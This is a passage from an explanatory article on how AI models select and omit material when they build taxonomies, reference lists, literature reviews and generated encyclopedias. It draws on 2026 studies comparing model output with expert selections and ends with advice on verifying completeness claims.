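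|---|---|---|
| Parasites and infections | 40 | 80 |
| Pesticides | 40 | 20 |
| Food supply | 40 | 20 |

Model A correctly answers 90% of the questions on parasites and infections and 60% of the others, while Model B correctly answers 75% of both. Parasites and infections make up one third of the questions in the first test and two thirds in the second, and neither division is wrong. Model B wins the first test by 75% to 70%, and Model A wins the second by 80% to 75%.

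The team could instead allocate questions in proportion to the number of papers on each subject. If half the papers concern parasites and infections, that subject gets 60 questions under either division. But the number of papers measures how much researchers have studied a subject, which may not match how much it harms bees.

Models divide the same material very differently. In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) had seven recent models sort the papers from each of 72 expert surveys of language-model research, about 53 papers per survey, into categories. The experts had used an average of 14 categories, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 11 and GPT-5.6-sol made 28. If a 280-question test were divided equally among the categories, each would get 20 questions under the experts' division, about 25 under Gemini's and 10 under GPT's. About 44% of GPT-5.6-sol's categories held a single paper,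 compared with 17% of the experts', so one paper could get as many questions as a busy area of research.

The experts' categories are not the only reasonable ones. For ten of the surveys, two people sorted the papers independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, their groupings scored 23 against each other, while the models' groupings scored 36 against the published surveys. People built deeper hierarchies than the models, with nearly five levels rather than three or four. When the researchers told earlier models to add levels, most did, but the extra levels mainly split the categories into fragments.

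### Reference lists from experts and models

Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, compared experts and models on eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic chose up to 50 of the most important references. Other students gave three mid-2025 systems a short description of the project and asked each system for up to 50 references. The experts then marked which of the systems' references were irrelevant. In total, the experts chose 194 references and the systems produced 701.

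| System | References | Also on the experts' lists | Relevant additions | Irrelevant | Experts' references missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 (48%) | 183 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 (38%) | 177 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 (13%) | 176 |

The percentages in the table are shares of each system's own list. Hell and colleagues give lower figures for irrelevant references (31%, 21% and 6%) because they divide by the combined human and model lists.

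Each system missed at least 90% of the experts' references, yet found more than 100 relevant works that the experts hadn't listed. Both results are probably exaggerated. A match required the same title and the same category, such as "review" or "recent", so a paper that both sides chose but classified differently counted as a miss. The experts also listed only about 24 works per project, so they may have known many of the additions and left them out.

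The models chose references that closely matched the keywords in the project descriptions, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. Newer models may have the same limitation. In July 2026, the team repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It invented no references and made no errors in bibliographic details, whereas 64% of the earlier systems' additions contained a mistake such as a wrong author. But it named only four of the expert's 14 references, the same number as ChatGPT-4o. One project is little evidence, but it illustrates how a reference list can become more accurate without becoming more representative.

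Systems that research a topic at length also select different papers than experts do. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven research agents only the topics of the 72 surveys, the best agent found 21% of the papers that the experts had cited. In a later test with three current agents, the figure rose to 25%, mainly because the agents listed more papers.

### Two selections, two arguments

The choice of papers can change what a review argues. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Claude picked the 31 it rated most relevant, and two researchers together chose their own 31. The two selections shared six papers, while random selections of that size would share three or four on average. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review of each selection, using the same prompt.

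The review of Claude's selection followed the field's dominant theory, in which innovations grow in small niches and then change the wider system. It treated problems mainly as failures of coordination. The review of the researchers' selection presented food systems as a political struggle and discussed inequality and the legacy of colonialism. Nobody had requested either viewpoint. The first review recommended research on power and the experience of poorer countries, but the second showed that existing studies already covered both subjects at length.

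The second review also had gaps, leaving out eleven of the 31 papers and listing criticisms of the dominant theory without explaining the theory. Lahlou and colleagues suggest that the model gives more space to ideas that more of the material discusses, regardless of their importance to the argument. One of the researchers needed eight hours to find the gaps and work in the missing papers.

This comparison can't establish which review represents the field better. It covers one topic, and the two researchers who judged the reviews had also chosen the papers for one of them. They were already interested in politics and regulation, so their selection is not a neutral standard. They also agreed only modestly when rating all 280 papers (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison still illustrates how much a review depends on a selection that its readers don't see.

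The team then had Claude criticise and rewrite the reviews over several rounds. Claude made the text more radical than the lead researcher wanted and added subjects, such as gender, that the papers hardly mentioned. This is only one example, but it shows that an emphasis can grow within a single conversation, without any training.

### Encyclopedias written by models

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, examined which Wikipedia pages had a counterpart in Grokipedia shortly after its launch, when it had just under 900,000 articles and English Wikipedia had about six million. With references and editing activity held constant, the chance of inclusion was 0.5% for a page in the least viewed of four groups and 83% for a page in the most viewed. A subject's absence from Grokipedia therefore largely reflects low page views on Wikipedia and is a poor sign that the subject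 is unimportant.

xAI hasn't published its method, so Grokipedia's selection may reflect a company decision more than the model's tendencies. Comparing individual articles wouldn't reveal the selection. In the political and conspiracy-related topics that Hadad and colleagues examined, paired articles described largely the same people and relationships.

In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote an encyclopedia from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and continuing with the subjects that each article linked to. The researchers compared 120,000 subjects from each model and found that only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three encyclopedias. Even when the models wrote about the same topic, such as the US civil rights movement, any two of them shared only about a fifth of their combined subjects.

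Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low overlap to real differences in what the models know, but chance may explain part of it. In the Babylon experiment, two identical runs of one model shared about 33% of their combined names, only slightly more than the 27% in a set of runs by three models. A subject missing from one generated encyclopedia may have been left out of that run by chance.

The models also covered subjects that Wikipedia does not. Of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, 433 had no Wikipedia article. The researchers found usable web evidence for 311 of these. That evidence supported 58% of the claims they checked, contradicted under 1%, and was inconclusive for the rest. They did not measure completeness or omissions.

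### Human selectivity and the scale of reuse

People's overviews are selective too, which is the best reason not to reject a model's overview just because it differs from theirs. A university syllabus has room for perhaps a few dozen readings, mostly works its author already knows. Researchers have traced some of Wikipedia's bias to the limited diversity of its editors, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026). Sahu and colleagues found that people cite their own and their co-authors' work more often than automatic methods do. A judge model rated those works about as relevant as the others, so citing poor work is less of a problem than possibly overlooking good work by strangers.

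Models can help with that. Even ChatGPT Deep Research, which gave the physicists the shortest list, offered 119 relevant additions along with 20 irrelevant ones. A model can also rework an overview in minutes to change what it covers or how it divides the field, which few human editors would have time to do.

The main counterargument is that a widely used model can cause the same omission in every course at once. Suppose 1,000 lecturers write their own syllabuses, and each has a 50% chance of leaving out a certain topic. If they choose independently, about 500 courses will cover it. If they all adopt one model's list, which has the same 50% chance of leaving it out, either every course covers the topic or none does. The average coverage is the same, but an omission from the shared list can also carry over into the tests and training data that developers build from it.

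Lecturers share textbooks and traditions, so they don't choose subjects independently. Wikipedia reaches more readers than any syllabus, but anyone can add a missing subject to it, and its edit histories and discussion pages record disagreements. Grokipedia users can propose changes, but a language model accepts or rejects them, and it may have the same tendencies that caused the omission.

### What asking again can reveal

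Repeating a request recovers some of the omitted material, but many omissions remain. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took medical questions from 20 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough expert reviews of medical evidence. They put each question to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all with web search. They posed as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and ran each combination of model and role four times, giving 36 answers per question.

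On average, an answer cited 39% of the studies in the corresponding review (63% for GPT-5.5, 37% for Claude and 17% for Gemini). The prompt asked for individual studies but not for all of them, so low figures for a single answer are partly expected. But if each answer had an independent 39% chance of including any given study, 36 answers together would almost certainly include all 442. Instead, 114 studies never appeared in any answer.

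Repeated answers added few studies because they were so similar. Two GPT-5.5 answers to the same prompt shared an average of 80% of the Cochrane studies that either one cited. Its twelve answers per question together cited 69% of the studies, compared with 63% for an average single answer, though this comparison is approximate because the two figures weight the reviews differently. Changing the prompt helped somewhat, since 43 studies appeared only when the user claimed to be a researcher.

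The missing studies were also smaller, with a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the studies the chatbots found. After adjustment for age, citations and free access, each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of appearing by 50%. Liu and colleagues could detect this bias, and count the 114 missing studies, only because the Cochrane reviewers had compiled the lists by other means.

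Lahlou and colleagues ran a small test of the same problem. The lead researcher knew of a relevant theory outside the mainstream, "arenas of development", and kept it from his colleagues to see whether their AI-assisted search would find it. The search missed it, and he added the theory to the review himself. Someone who didn't know the theory would have had no reason to ask the model about it.

Combining runs can strengthen a bias toward well-known subjects. Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only the items that recur across several runs, for more stable results. When they kept only the names that appeared in all three runs of a group, about 40% of an average run's names remained. Popular names recur more often than obscure ones, so this method probably removes the obscure ones first. To find neglected subjects, it would be better to keep every item and check those that appear only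 once.

### Sound uses and claims that need outside evidence

A model-produced overview is a good source of leads, because a person can check each one and a bad lead wastes little time. Lahlou and colleagues recommend using models this way, to sort a large set of papers and point researchers to the ones that deserve a full reading. Drafting questions is also a sound use if people check the answers and base each topic's share of the questions on a source other than the overview. For the honeybee test, that source could be records of why colonies died.

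To claim that a model-produced overview is complete, we need to compare it with an independently compiled list, such as a systematic review. Estimates based on the overlap between lists also need an independently compiled list. A list from a second model may not be enough, since all three chatbots missed the same 114 medical studies.

The space an overview gives a topic depends on how the overview divides the field and which papers it draws on, so claims that one topic matters more than another need evidence about the field itself. Records of real cases can settle which topics matter most to a clinic or a beekeeper. In a subject such as food policy, where experts disagree about what matters, several specialists could rank the topics separately and publish their disagreements with the ranking.

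The claim that nobody has studied a subject needs the most care, because it can discourage the work that would correct it. The review of Claude's selection called for research that was already among the 280 papers. Before making such a claim, a researcher should search for the subject directly, including under the terms that neighbouring fields use, and ask people who work in those fields. If the search finds nothing, the overview should list the databases, terms, languages and dates searched.
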